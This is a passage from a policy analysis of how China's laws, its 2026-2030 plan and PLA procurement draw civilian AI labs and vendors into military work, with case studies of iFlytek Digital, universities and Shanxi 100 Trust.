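The law also provides for a coordination mechanism between the State Council and the CMC, but does not specify who belongs to it or how often they should meet. At lower levels, local governments and the military bodies stationed in their area may hold joint meetings, as they already could under the 2009 text. Each side then carries out the decisions within its own powers. A garrison that wanted help from a local AI lab could raise the matter at such a meeting, but the city government would have to handle any civilian part of the request.

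### What the 15th Five-Year Plan adds

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 gives AI a large place in both civilian and military policy. In the civilian chapters of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, translated into English by EUCLERA, the government promises to study building ultra-large computing clusters. It also wants to make progress on AI agents, robots and swarm intelligence, and to explore "pathways towards general AI". Companies are to take on more national research tasks, and those that lead a project will have more freedom to choose their methods and partners and to distribute the funds.

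This would give the state more influence over private research while leaving technical decisions to the companies. The state usually chooses the problem that a company-led national project has to solve. The plan is more explicit about the national laboratories, which it describes as a "mission-driven, task-oriented" system.

The government promises to strengthen algorithm registration, transparency management and security assessment, and to manage AI risks throughout a system's life. It also promises a better system for evaluating what models can do. It does not assign this work to a particular agency in these passages, so the existing regulators may have to decide among themselves who does it.

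The plan's AI chapters do not mention the PLA. In the defence chapters, which come much later, the government calls for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and of ways to counter them, and for an "intelligent military system" built on networks and data. Janes interprets the plan as prioritising the PLA's shift towards intelligentised warfare.

A separate chapter of the plan links the civilian and military sides. In it, the government promises better channels for bringing civilian technology into the PLA, shared resources, compatible military and civilian standards, and more work on how the military submits its needs. Major infrastructure must also meet defence requirements. Since the AI chapters treat computing as infrastructure, planners might apply this rule to a large computing cluster, though the plan does not say so.

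The 2021 plan named AI in its passage on military-civil collaboration, which Kania quotes, but the corresponding chapter in the new plan refers only to "emerging domains" and frontier technology. Officials may have wanted to avoid the foreign attention that the fusion label attracted, or they may have preferred a broader phrase. Because AI is so prominent elsewhere in the plan, the change is unlikely to mean that they have lost interest in its military uses.

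### A coordinated system or rival bureaucracies?

Much of the evidence for a coordinated system comes from its structure. Xi leads the Party, the CMC and the fusion commission, and the science commission answers to the Party leadership. Several CMC departments have offices for fusion work. The State Council and the CMC also have a legal duty to coordinate, and in the 2025 regulations they agreed on detailed rules and divided the enforcement between them.

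Kania found that military-civil fusion had made more progress in emerging industries than in traditional arms production. AI is an emerging industry whose developers had commercial customers and private investors before the PLA took much interest, so officials had fewer old monopolies to break up.

An organisation chart cannot show whether officials share information or settle disputes. Kania lists the Party commission, SASTIND and the industry ministry's fusion department, and concludes that how effectively they coordinate is "difficult to ascertain". The 2023 reform added another commission with fusion duties, with no public explanation of how it would work with the first. Some overlap may be useful, since a company that one office ignores can try another, but it can also let each office claim credit for successes and leave difficult work to the others.

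The arms industry provides older evidence of poor coordination. Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Jinping Has Further Boosted the Military-Industrial Group of China* describes the industry as fairly closed, with research largely confined to particular companies or units. It quotes a 2017 article in which a Chinese centre for promoting fusion projects complained about monopolies, restrictive standards and isolated channels of information. The centre had an interest in drawing attention to these barriers because its job was to remove them, and its complaint predates most of today's AI developers. The civilian side has more recent coordination problems. RAND criticises the inefficient allocation of AI chips to companies, in a field where the government has made coordination a priority.

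Repeated reforms also point towards weak coordination. The Party created the fusion commission in 2017, the legislature made a coordination mechanism compulsory in 2020, and the Party created the science commission in 2023. Yet in 2026 the government was still promising to align military and civilian planning, policies and standards. This suggests that the leadership considers the work unfinished, though it does not prove failure, because Chinese plans often repeat old goals.

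Both readings can be partly true. The leadership can probably coordinate the two tracks for a priority project or an important rule, especially when Xi takes an interest. Routine cooperation seems looser and may depend on which officials know each other. The recent removals, which extended to the fusion commission's office, may also have weakened this cooperation.

Weak coordination may give a civilian lab room to delay or to choose the work it prefers if several offices make competing requests. But it also means nobody can reliably assure the lab about military use, because the regulator that clears a model for release does not control what the industry ministry encourages.

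## Can a lab be made to take military work?

Chinese law gives the state wide powers over a civilian lab once the country has mobilised against a threat. In peacetime, officials can demand information and hold a military supplier to work it has accepted, but none of the main statutes clearly lets the PLA order an uninvolved lab to build something. Regulators, investors and Party officials can also press a company without citing any law.

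### The National Defense Law

Article 7 of the 2020 National Defense Law, which the National People's Congress has published in English, gives every enterprise and public institution a duty to support national defence. An official can appeal to this duty at any time, but the article sets no procedure and does not specify what a company must hand over. The law leaves penalties to other statutes. An official who wanted a lab to adapt its model for the navy would need a more specific power, unless the lab agreed in order to look patriotic.

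Article 51 allows the state to requisition property for mobilisation, with compensation. Under Article 53, companies must do their share of militia and reserve work, and local military service bodies recruit on the orders of the State Council and the CMC. The military therefore has an official reason to deal with a lab's staff even if the lab sells it nothing.

### Intelligence and data laws

Claims that no Chinese company can refuse the state often rest on the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 obliges organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help, and under Article 5 these include the intelligence bodies of the PLA, the police and state security. They do not need an emergency to ask. Anyone who obstructs them risks a warning or up to 15 days' detention under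 Article 28, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

An agency could plausibly use these articles to get a lab's user records, or its help in sorting intercepted messages. Guidance software for a drone would be harder to justify as intelligence work. But a lab would have to contest a broad reading of the law in courts that are not meaningfully independent of the Party, as Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* points out.

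The Data Security Law of 2021 is narrower. Article 35 allows the police and state security agencies to obtain data to protect national security or investigate crimes, after a strict approval procedure, and requires organisations to cooperate. It does not list the PLA. Under Article 48, a company that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000), and its responsible managers face smaller fines. The power applies to existing data, which might include a model's trained parameters, but it does not oblige anyone to write new software.

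An order under either law would probably stay secret, so the absence of published cases involving AI labs would be weak evidence that agencies leave them alone.

### What the mobilisation law requires in peacetime

The National Defense Mobilization Law contains the most detailed powers. The legislature revised it in August 2026, for the first time since 2010, and Berliner Zeitung's *China* reported its entry into force on 1 October. The revised law defines mobilisation as action to "convert economic and social strength into national defense capabilities", as translated in China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026).

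The table draws on the final text of the law in 党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026) and on the April 2026 draft hosted by NPC Observer. The Party's propaganda department runs 党建网. Legislators renumbered many articles between the two versions and may also have changed their wording.

| Power | When it applies | What a lab might have to do | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of resources | Peacetime and mobilisation | Report its equipment, capacity or specialists | 26 (final) |
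| Defence requirements for listed projects and products | Peacetime | Build military functions into a listed product | 26–28 (draft) |
| Reserve capacity | Peacetime, for organisations with military production or research tasks | Keep technology, data, software and a trained team ready | 45 (draft) |
| Priority production | After a mobilisation decision | Deliver military orders on time, or serve military suppliers first | 47 (draft) |
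| Defence service | After a mobilisation decision | Release staff to support the armed forces | 55–59 (draft) |
| Requisition and expropriation | After a mobilisation decision, if reserves fall short | Give up premises or equipment | 63–64 (final) |
| Special measures | After a mobilisation decision | Accept state control of information networks | 73 (final) |

Answering the survey is the peacetime duty most likely to affect an ordinary AI lab. Government statisticians collect the information and pass it to the local mobilisation office. Xu Kui, a professor at the PLA's National Defense University, said in China Military Online's *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (2026) that the revision added a legal duty for those surveyed to supply data. A lab that reported its computing clusters and senior engineers would be telling officials what they could ask for later, though reporting them would not itself be military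 work.

The list of defence-related products could be more intrusive. Under the draft, the State Council's planning agency and CMC departments compile the list together, and military bodies then state what they need from each item. A company that makes a listed product must follow defence standards in its design. The draft does not identify the products. If officials listed AI computing centres or a class of robots, their makers would have to build for military needs in peacetime, even if they had never signed a contract with the PLA.

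Reserve duties apply only to organisations that have taken on military research, production or maintenance. They must hold exercises and keep what they need to expand that work. Article 46 of the draft refers to market mechanisms and to "encouraging and supporting" organisations to take part, which suggests that entry is meant to be voluntary. But a company that has joined can be penalised if it lets its reserve capacity lapse.

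Article 77 of the draft also penalises companies that refuse or deliberately delay military procurement. Some other offences in the penalty chapter apply only after a mobilisation decision, but this one has no such limit. Read literally, it might cover a lab that refused to sell to the military in peacetime. A narrower reading fits the rest of the draft better, because Article 43 links military production to wartime procurement and Article 47 covers fulfilling contracts after mobilisation. The PLA's practice of advertising for bids also supports the narrower reading.

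### What changes after a mobilisation decision

Under Article 13 of the final law, the legislature's Standing Committee decides on general or partial mobilisation when China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or development interests are under threat. The president then issues the order, and the State Council and the CMC carry it out. If the threat is direct and needs an immediate response, Article 14 lets the State Council and the CMC take mobilisation measures before the Standing Committee decides, reporting to it as they do so.

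China does not have to be at war for any of this. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) says the new wording probably widens the range of cases and could allow mobilisation short of war. The words "development interests" are new, and the law does not define them. Hung Pu-chao, a Taiwanese political scientist, told Deutsche Welle that they could extend to technology and supply chains, and that China's leaders would judge for themselves whether a threat existed. The change is one of degree, because the 2010 law already allowed requisition in a national security crisis, as the Institute also notes.

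Once mobilisation begins, a lab can have military obligations even if the military is not its customer. Article 47 of the draft requires companies with military tasks to deliver on time, and requires anyone who supplies them with technology, data or software to serve them first. This rule would cover a lab that had only licensed its model to a defence contractor. Under Article 10 of the final law, a lab with no such connection would still have to complete any mobilisation task the state assigned to it. Article 10 is short and general, and it is probably the strongest basis for ordering such a lab to do new work.

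The power to take property covers civilian resources, which the draft defines as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials. This clearly includes data centres, but it is less clear that it includes model parameters, particularly since the articles on production name data and software and this definition does not. Officials could get round this by taking the servers that store the model.

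PLA units must submit their needs rather than seize property themselves. A government at county level or above then organises the requisition, registers the property and gives the owner a receipt. The whole mobilisation system divides the work this way. The planning agency has set up a new department for the daily work of the national mobilisation commission. According to an analysis reported by UDN, the army states needs, the commission coordinates and local governments deliver. A lab would therefore probably receive its order from the city government.

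Under the old law, the authorities had to return requisitioned property after use or pay compensation. The final version adds expropriation. According to Deutsche Welle, it has no rule on returning expropriated property and promises only fair compensation for direct economic losses. This distinction may not mean much for an AI model, because officials can return a server and keep a copy of everything on it.

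The state can also call on a lab's employees. UDN reports that men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 owe defence service, with some exemptions, and that the draft waives these age limits for people with special technical skills. Organisations in telecoms, network security and defence research must form specialist teams. AI developers are not listed by name, but many of them work in one of these fields. Under Article 59 of the draft, military authorities command the teams that support combat operations. In a war, the military could therefore gain authority over some of a company's engineers that it does not have in peacetime.

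If a company refuses, the government orders it to comply by a deadline, then compels it, and may fine it, though the draft gives no figure for the fine. Managers face a greater risk under Article 380 of the Criminal Law, which covers refusing or deliberately delaying military orders in wartime. Serious cases carry up to five years in prison, or more if the consequences are grave.

Commentators have had few real cases to examine so far. The Institute for the Study of War names AI and drones as sectors that Beijing could mobilise, but neither it nor Domino Theory gives an example of an order to an AI company. The earlier law may rarely have been used for such orders. Liu Ruiqiang, a legal scholar in Beijing, warned in 2022 that its provisions were so general that they risked becoming "zombie clauses", according to Deutsche Welle. Chinese officials say they will now write supporting rules, which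 may settle whether an AI model counts as a civilian resource.

### Pressure without an order

A private company usually has a Party organisation if it employs at least three Party members. The organisation's formal job is to guide the company in obeying the law and to look after its members. It can also pass on what the local Party leadership wants. It has no general power to assign engineers to a project, but a founder has reason to listen to it because it involves people with direct access to his regulators.

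Small state shareholdings give officials a more formal position. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained one of three board seats. The buyer's owners included an internet fund that the Cyberspace Administration had helped to set up, so the main purpose was probably to control online content. Such a director would hear about a lab's plans early and could raise a military request in private, but the ByteDance stake is not evidence that this has happened.

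State investors have simpler leverage, because they can refuse a company further funding, and their funds can be large. One military-civil fusion fund launched in 2016 reportedly raised about 30.2 billion yuan ($4.4 billion) in its first round, according to Kania. A start-up that depends on such a fund would find it hard to refuse the work the fund was set up to promote, while a lab that supports itself with commercial revenue can look for other investors.

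Exit restrictions make it harder for researchers to avoid working for the PLA by taking a job abroad, though they do not oblige anyone to do that work. The Western Journal's *China Poises to Flip Its Entire Civilian Economy into War Mode* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that China has imposed new exit restrictions on citizens connected with sensitive technology and export controls. The Western Journal is a partisan American outlet and a weak source for Chinese policy, so the scope of the restrictions needs better confirmation.

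Some technology workers may also belong to militia units. Thorne (2024) discussed the likely wartime roles of private companies alongside those of "new-type" militias in testimony to a US congressional commission. Militia members are part of the reserve system and must attend training, so an engineer in a unit has a personal obligation regardless of the employer's contracts. A company militia would not show that the military was using the company's models.

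The treatment of Jack Ma is the example Chinese founders are most likely to remember. In October 2020 Ma, who founded the e-commerce company Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Days later the authorities stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, and he largely disappeared from public view for about three months. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion). Regulators had genuine concerns about Ant's lending and Alibaba's market power, and the dispute had nothing to do with the PLA. But the case showed how much officials can do to a large private company with ordinary regulatory tools, which is warning enough for a lab considering whether to refuse a military request.

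### Compulsion or incentive?

Some analysts think a lab's consent is irrelevant. Hoffman, in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, argues that AI developers are directly accountable to wartime mobilisation planning. Her example of what the law treats as a "mobilizable asset" is Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. She adds that critical technology must be permanently dual-use. Yang Tai-yuan, who chairs a security consultancy in Taiwan, goes further and calls the revised law a "blank check" (quoted in Domino Theory).

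Hoffman is right that the state could mobilise a model such as Kimi K3, but her point about a permanent dual-use requirement goes beyond the draft law she analyses. Under the draft, only organisations with military tasks must stockpile software and data, and only makers of listed products must build in defence functions. Other labs must answer surveys and complete any preparation the law assigns them, but the draft contains no general rule that their products must suit the PLA.

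Yang's description also omits the formal conditions. Mobilisation needs a decision by the country's leadership, requisition is allowed only when reserves cannot meet the need in time, and some property is exempt. Zhang Han, a spokesperson for China's Taiwan affairs office, relied on such conditions when she told Taiwanese companies in September that they need not worry. Her assurance is only partly convincing, because the leadership decides whether the conditions are met and no independent court would review its decision.

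Kania argues that most participation is voluntary and encouraged by government incentives. These include funds, competitions, local zones and industry alliances. One alliance, in Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district, had grown to about 600 members. She also finds that some newer companies have made military-civil fusion central to their business. Thousands of organisations bid for PLA contracts without any visible compulsion, which supports her view.

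The evidence that companies resist is thinner. Domino Theory cites researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology who estimated that China's drone industry could meet only 60 per cent of the country's wartime needs. It attributes most of the gap to the difficulty of mobilising civilian firms, citing a Beijing defence think tank called Dong Fang Hong. This shows that legal powers alone do not produce military output. But the think tank's complaint is that resources are useless if officials cannot find, organise and allocate them in time, which does not show that companies refused to help.

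Refusals are also hard to count. A company that wants to avoid military work can ignore a tender, say it lacks staff or quote too high a price, and none of these leaves a record of dissent. The public evidence is therefore likely to miss resistance as well as informal pressure, and the bidding data cannot show how many firms felt free to stay away.

Incentives explain peacetime participation better than compulsion does. The mobilisation law reserves its harshest powers for a declared mobilisation. This conclusion is weaker for a lab that owns something the PLA badly wants and cannot buy elsewhere. Officials would have a stronger reason to press such a lab, and the general pattern of small contracts and willing bidders is weak evidence of how they would treat it.

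### A refusal in peacetime

Suppose a private lab in Chengdu has a language model that a naval institute wants for drafting operational plans. If the institute publishes a tender, the lab can ignore it. The institute will probably buy from another supplier. If the lab's model is open-weight, the institute may hire an integrator to adapt it anyway.

If the institute approaches the lab directly, the lab can still decline. The institute cannot command it, and the intelligence and data laws are a poor basis for demanding a planning tool. The institute could ask local officials to invoke the penalty for refusing military procurement, if the final law kept that penalty unchanged. The officials would have to argue that it applies to a company with no military task and no contract. A lab that already held a defence contract would be in a much weaker position, because it would have duties under that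 contract and perhaps reserve capacity to maintain.

The harder part would come afterwards, when a city official might visit to explain how important the project is. A state investor might postpone its next payment, or a regulator might ask further questions about a pending model filing. Each of these actions could have an ordinary reason, and the lab would have no way to prove a connection. It would also have good reason to keep the dispute private, whereas Anthropic, an American developer, openly refused the Pentagon's terms.

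A compromise seems the most likely result. The lab might license its model to an integrator and stay out of the naval project itself, or offer help with logistics instead of operations. A well-funded lab with a popular product could perhaps keep refusing, since local officials also want it to succeed and pay taxes. These are guesses based on the means of pressure available.

### A refusal under mobilisation

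Now suppose a crisis over Taiwan leads the Standing Committee to order a partial mobilisation. The navy submits its need through the mobilisation system, and the Chengdu government assigns the lab a task with a deadline. The lab can no longer stay silent, because Article 10 requires it to complete the task.

If the lab refuses, the city can order it to comply and then force it to. Officials could take over its servers, have them modified for military use, and call up engineers for defence service. If the authorities treated the situation as wartime, the lab's managers could face prosecution. The lab might appeal, but Article 75 of the draft allows lawsuits and administrative reviews to be suspended when a mobilisation order prevents them from proceeding normally, so the navy could have been using the model for months before a court heard the case.

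The navy could run a seized model without the lab's agreement, and its own specialists could probably adapt it for simple tasks. Retraining it on naval data or finding out why it made dangerous mistakes would be much easier with help from the people who built it. The state could order those people to turn up, but it would have trouble telling whether an engineer who made slow progress was resisting or had a difficult problem.

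## How does military work reach civilian suppliers in practice?

Most of the civilian suppliers that outsiders can identify got their military work by bidding for it. The best evidence comes from the two Georgetown University procurement studies, one by McFaul and colleagues on who won the contracts and one by Probasco and colleagues on what the PLA had asked for.

### How the researchers found the contracts

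McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 award notices. Most announce the winner of a competition and name up to three bidders. The rest announce that the buyer will use a single supplier without competition. The buyer was usually the PLA and occasionally a defence conglomerate.

The researchers searched a larger set of notices for hundreds of Chinese terms, such as "neural network" and "swarm". They sorted the results by keywords in the project titles and by asking GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model, whether each purchase met their definition of AI-related. A person decided the cases where the two methods gave different results. The model also extracted names and prices, and the researchers checked a sample of its work by hand.

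Their definition covers any purchase that "may involve" AI, including hardware that could carry it and the collection or labelling of data, and excludes only medical systems. A drone or a flight simulator can qualify. Many of the contract winners therefore sell equipment or ordinary software and would not call themselves AI labs.

The study counts 1,560 winners among 3,789 bidders, but the researchers looked closely only at the 338 that won at least twice. They credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent if the subsidiary's website named the parent. They relied mainly on websites to sort the 338 into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and nontraditional vendors, so a company with an undisclosed state shareholder would count as a nontraditional vendor.

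The data is missing classified purchases and a set of contracts from the first four months of 2023. About a quarter of the notices have no price. The totals include the 1,222 organisations that won only one contract, but nobody has sorted them by type. The study's best-known finding, that nearly three-quarters of suppliers are nontraditional vendors, therefore applies only to organisations that won more than one contract.

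### Many small contracts and fewer large ones

The 2,090 notices with prices add up to $535.5 million over two years, an average of about $256,000 each. The total is very small compared with a defence budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. The table covers the repeat winners.

| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Total published value | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
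| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The figure of 40 state-owned enterprises comes from subtracting the other two groups from 338. Their contract count is an estimate based on their average award and the 21 per cent of their contracts that have no price.

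Nontraditional vendors won nearly half of these contracts but only about 26 per cent of the money. They won an average of three contracts each and earned roughly $415,000 each over the two years, excluding contracts without a price. State-owned enterprises won about ten each, and their average contract was more than four times as large. The research institutes inside state-owned groups alone won $132.9 million, more than all 243 nontraditional vendors together. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a defence conglomerate, was the most successful state-owned bidder, with 90 contracts.

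The organisations that won only once received about $148 million in total, an average of about $164,000 each. That average is close to the figure for nontraditional vendors, so many of these organisations may be similar small firms.

McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 PLA award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. They report this as growth of 16 per cent, but it is 20 per cent. They may have divided the increase by the later total, which gives about 17 per cent. They report that the total value of the awards grew more slowly, by 12.5 per cent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. Two eight-month periods are too short to establish a trend.

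The study's figures on competition also need care. Nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts they bid for, and state-owned enterprises won 63 per cent. McFaul and colleagues think this challenges the idea that state-owned firms face little competition. But these rates cover only organisations that had already won twice, and the notices list only the three strongest bids. The two groups may also have competed for different kinds of work.

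Two-thirds of the 243 nontraditional vendors started after 2010, and at least 208 had less than $10 million in registered capital, the sum that shareholders have promised to invest. Seventy-three are based in Beijing. Only five of the 338 repeat winners of all types have their headquarters in Zhejiang, a leading AI province where Unitree is based. The typical supplier in this data is a little-known company near the PLA's offices and the older arms industry.

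### iFlytek Digital

iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, more than any other nontraditional vendor. They included a system for processing and translating speech and another to support decision-making. Both match things the PLA was asking for at the time. Probasco and colleagues found requests for software that could translate live audio and recognise the voices of important leaders in recordings.

iFlytek Digital used to belong to iFlytek, one of China's best-known speech recognition firms. iFlytek helped to build a voice surveillance system for the Chinese authorities, and in 2019 the US government put it on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but iFlytek executives were the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership group, so McFaul and colleagues believe the two companies are still linked.

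The sale may have been meant to keep military business away from a listed company with foreign customers, or to protect the smaller firm from American restrictions. It may also have had an ordinary commercial reason. The public evidence does not establish the motive, or whether the two companies still share engineers or software.

The separation affects how outsiders count military suppliers. iFlytek Digital does not describe itself as part of another organisation, so its contracts appear under its own name. But Defense One's *The big threat left out of Xi's parade* (2025), a press report on the study, lists iFlytek itself among the PLA's small suppliers. The report treats the two companies as one, but the ownership records do not support this. iFlytek could truthfully say it did not win these contracts, even if the products used its technology.

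### Civilian universities as suppliers

Universities make up 51 of the 55 research institutions that won at least two contracts. Some belong to the Seven Sons, which won 114 contracts between them. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation with many institutes, won 92. The Seven Sons and the Academy together won almost half of the research institutions' contracts, and most of the rest went to universities under the education ministry or local governments.

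Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua University won seven. One of Tsinghua's was for software that generates virtual targets to deceive or test the AI in drones. Shanghai Jiao Tong won a project on ways to control a decision-making neural network. Both universities already had cooperation agreements with defence conglomerates.

Other winners had little visible connection with the military. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute rates Chinese universities by the risk that work with them will benefit the PLA or the security services. Of the 51 universities, it rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and it had not assessed the other eight. East China Normal University, which it rated low, won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles understand their surroundings. Beijing University of Technology, which it had not assessed,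 built a prototype that helps a swarm of machines navigate together.

McFaul and colleagues treat all this work as military rather than basic research. That is convincing for the swarm prototype but less certain for a Beijing Jiaotong University project on measuring uncertainty in reinforcement learning, a method that trains software by trial and error. The PLA could use the results to test a weapon, but a civilian robotics lab might want them too. McFaul's team often had little more than a title to judge by, and the PLA writes many titles to obscure the system involved, with some referring only to "a certain type" of drone.

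A university that does military work can lose foreign partners. In September 2024 a US House of Representatives committee report criticised Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua for their defence ties. The University of Michigan then ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong, and the University of California, Berkeley, ended its partnership with Tsinghua. The average contract award is about $161,000, which alone hardly justifies such a loss. A university may care more about its standing with the government, or its leaders may not follow what each research group sells.

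### What the PLA asks for

The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied include open tenders, invitations to quote a price and early notices of what a unit intended to buy. There were more than 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards, but these numbers do not give a success rate, because one project can produce several requests and the PLA may not publish the result.

Many requests concerned finding things at sea. The PLA wanted software that could recognise submarines from sonar recordings, track ships by combining data from different sensors, and help torpedoes home in on a target. It also asked for algorithms to calculate satellite orbits. Probasco and colleagues connect this interest to American strengths in submarines and space systems, which the PLA would have to overcome in a war over Taiwan.

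Other requests concerned influencing people. One unit wanted a system that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, turn them into a library of fakes, and let users swap faces in videos. Another request was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. The PLA also wanted software to detect such fakes, and a language model to study the online behaviour of people it might try to influence.

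Many of the procurement requests are more mundane. One security project called for more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and more than 130 pairs of translation glasses. Other units wanted better forecasts of fog and waves, translations from Ukrainian, or tools to spot intruders on a computer network. Several wanted to examine phones, possibly those of the PLA's own staff, for signs of gambling.

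This range helps explain why civilian firms can compete. A company that sells face recognition to office buildings could adapt it for a barracks gate without learning to make weapons. Some buyers name the commercial products they want. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick report requests for DJI drones, Unitree robot dogs and iFlytek algorithms, and some tenders name DeepSeek or Alibaba models.

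A supplier cannot always tell from the product how dangerous the work is. A map of the seabed can help a biologist study fish or a navy hunt submarines. Probasco and colleagues assumed a military or security purpose in such cases because the customer was the PLA. A bidder would also know who the customer was, and might see a fuller specification than the public did, but would not necessarily learn which weapon would use its software.

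The study describes themes in the requests but does not count how often each appeared, because some requests were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks. It also leaves most robots, autonomous vehicles and chips for later studies. The public evidence does not show what share of the PLA's AI purchases are for striking uses such as deepfakes and submarine hunting.

### Getting permission to sell

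A company that wants to develop or make weapons has traditionally needed four credentials. The first is a production licence from SASTIND, the arms-industry regulator, for items in an official catalogue. The second is a secrecy qualification, which depends on staff checks and on how well the company protects its premises, computers and documents. The company must also run a quality system that meets GJB 9001, a military standard that adds requirements to the civilian ISO 9001. Finally, the PLA has to register it as an equipment supplier, which involves a review of its finances, record and technical ability. The PLA has since combined this review with the quality check.

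Small software purchases probably do not require all of these credentials. A weather forecasting tool is unlikely to be in the weapons catalogue, and a company can bid for an unclassified project without handling state secrets. The credentials matter more to a supplier that wants to move beyond such purchases. For example, it might win a public contract for a prototype but need a secrecy qualification to work on the classified version.

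Many requests, though not all, also require bidders to have operated for at least three years. Probasco and colleagues point out that this excludes newcomers who may have better ideas, whereas the United States and NATO have set up programmes to work with start-ups. They cite requests for models from DeepSeek, founded in 2023, as evidence that the rule is not universal. This is weak evidence, because an older company could meet the requirement and supply a DeepSeek model.

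Short deadlines add to the difficulty. If a buyer wants a finished system within three to six months, a company without the right paperwork may not have time to get it, while firms that have already paid for secure offices and trained staff can respond at once. Fast procurement may therefore favour established suppliers, even though the PLA seems to want new ones.

Many buyers also insist on Chinese technology. A developer that built its software on chips from the American company Nvidia might have to rewrite parts of it for Huawei chips. But the PLA does not always require Chinese technology. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, including one from a PLA laboratory for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which US rules bar from export to China.

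Civilian suppliers face the highest barriers in major weapons. In the past, most of these contracts were open only to state-owned defence companies, and buyers usually chose one without a competition. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, is one of the first known exceptions. It sold the PLA Rocket Force a complete military drone, the TB-001, which has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan.

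Tengden had ties to the state, though. Its founder had worked on fighter jets as a senior engineer at a state-owned aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested heavily in the company. McFaul and colleagues still count it as a nontraditional vendor because it does not report state ownership. An AI start-up without such ties would find it harder to follow Tengden's example.

### Shanxi 100 Trust

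The case of Shanxi 100 Trust suggests that clearance does not guarantee a supplier's honesty. The company has 266 employees and is based in Taiyuan, Shanxi province. According to Charles Sun's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), it is privately owned, has clearance for classified projects and won some of the PLA's largest contracts to install DeepSeek models. It also sells to a defence conglomerate that makes missiles and rockets, and claims that Xi has reviewed its products three times.

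On 8 February 2026 the PLA's procurement website announced that 100 Trust had submitted false documents in a bid. The procurement department of the Cyberspace Force banned the company for a year from selling to any part of the armed forces. The ban also covers the company's legal representative and the agent who handled the bid, perhaps to stop them from returning under another company name.

Sun does not give the value of the contracts or say what was false in the documents. A company might exaggerate its experience, forge a certificate or claim abilities that its software lacks, and these deceptions would have very different consequences for the soldiers who use the product. The penalty does not show that the systems 100 Trust had delivered were faulty. It is also unclear whether the PLA later checked them.

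Sun thinks the speed that helps small private firms win contracts also tempts them to overstate what they can do. That is plausible, especially with such short deadlines, but he also writes that false bidding documents are common in PLA procurement, so state-owned companies may submit them too. One case is not enough to show that private AI firms cheat more often than state-owned companies.

Sun also thinks that the removal of so many senior officers has helped private firms. He argues that state-owned suppliers relied on long relationships with officials who are now gone, while small companies can compete on speed. But the removals could equally push nervous officials towards state-owned suppliers. Award data from 2025 and 2026, sorted by type of supplier, would help test both ideas.

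His broader claim, that private firms deliver most of the work, is too strong for the evidence he takes from Georgetown. He treats the 338 repeat winners as if they were all the winners, and he counts firms but ignores the size of their contracts. Among repeat winners, state-owned enterprises received more than twice as much money as nontraditional vendors did.

### Is the state directing suppliers or just buying from them?

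The award notices mostly record buying and selling. When 100 Trust broke the rules, the PLA refused to do business with it, much as a large customer would. None of the vendors in the two studies appears to have been ordered to take part.

But the PLA differs from an ordinary customer because the state that buys the software also controls who may handle its secrets. Hvylya's *China's defense AI experiments move faster than the Pentagon can procure* reports that the state also subsidises companies that adapt civilian products for military use.

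Researchers at Britain's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security see this indirect influence across China's AI industry. In a passage quoted by Defense One, they write that government funding "shapes the wider environment" for AI firms "rather than mandating direct control". The passage covers only funding, so it does not rule out direct control by other means, but it fits the procurement data well.

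The state could also influence firms through their access to computing power. Sun argues that American export controls have made private firms more dependent on Chinese chips and on the authorities who influence access to them. In his view, this makes firms want to look loyal, and a PLA contract is a good way to do so. His evidence is mainly that 100 Trust advertises its use of Chinese components, but the company might do that simply because its customers ask for them.

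The case that suppliers bid freely, as in an ordinary market, is much weaker for those the state owns. State-owned enterprises and research institutions together received about three-quarters of the money that went to repeat winners. A ministry or parent company can tell such an organisation to bid, and the award notice would look the same as if it had volunteered. The evidence that suppliers choose freely therefore comes mostly from the nontraditional vendors, and some of them also have hidden ties to the state.

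Defense One notes that the United States has not sanctioned most of the small companies the PLA uses. Most of them are young and obscure, which is reason enough for American officials to have missed them. Defense One instead concludes that China uses them to trick foreign consumers into buying from firms that strengthen its military, but the Georgetown study does not support that.

It is also unclear how much credit China's policies deserve. The number of new vendors rose in 2015–2017, when 73 of the 243 started, just as Xi was promoting military-civil fusion. But China's technology sector was booming in the same years, and many of these firms might have appeared anyway, a question McFaul and colleagues leave open.

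Informal pressure would leave no trace in a competitive bid, so single-supplier purchases, where the PLA chooses a company without competition, may be a better place to look for it. Even then, the PLA may have chosen the company because no other firm makes what it needs.

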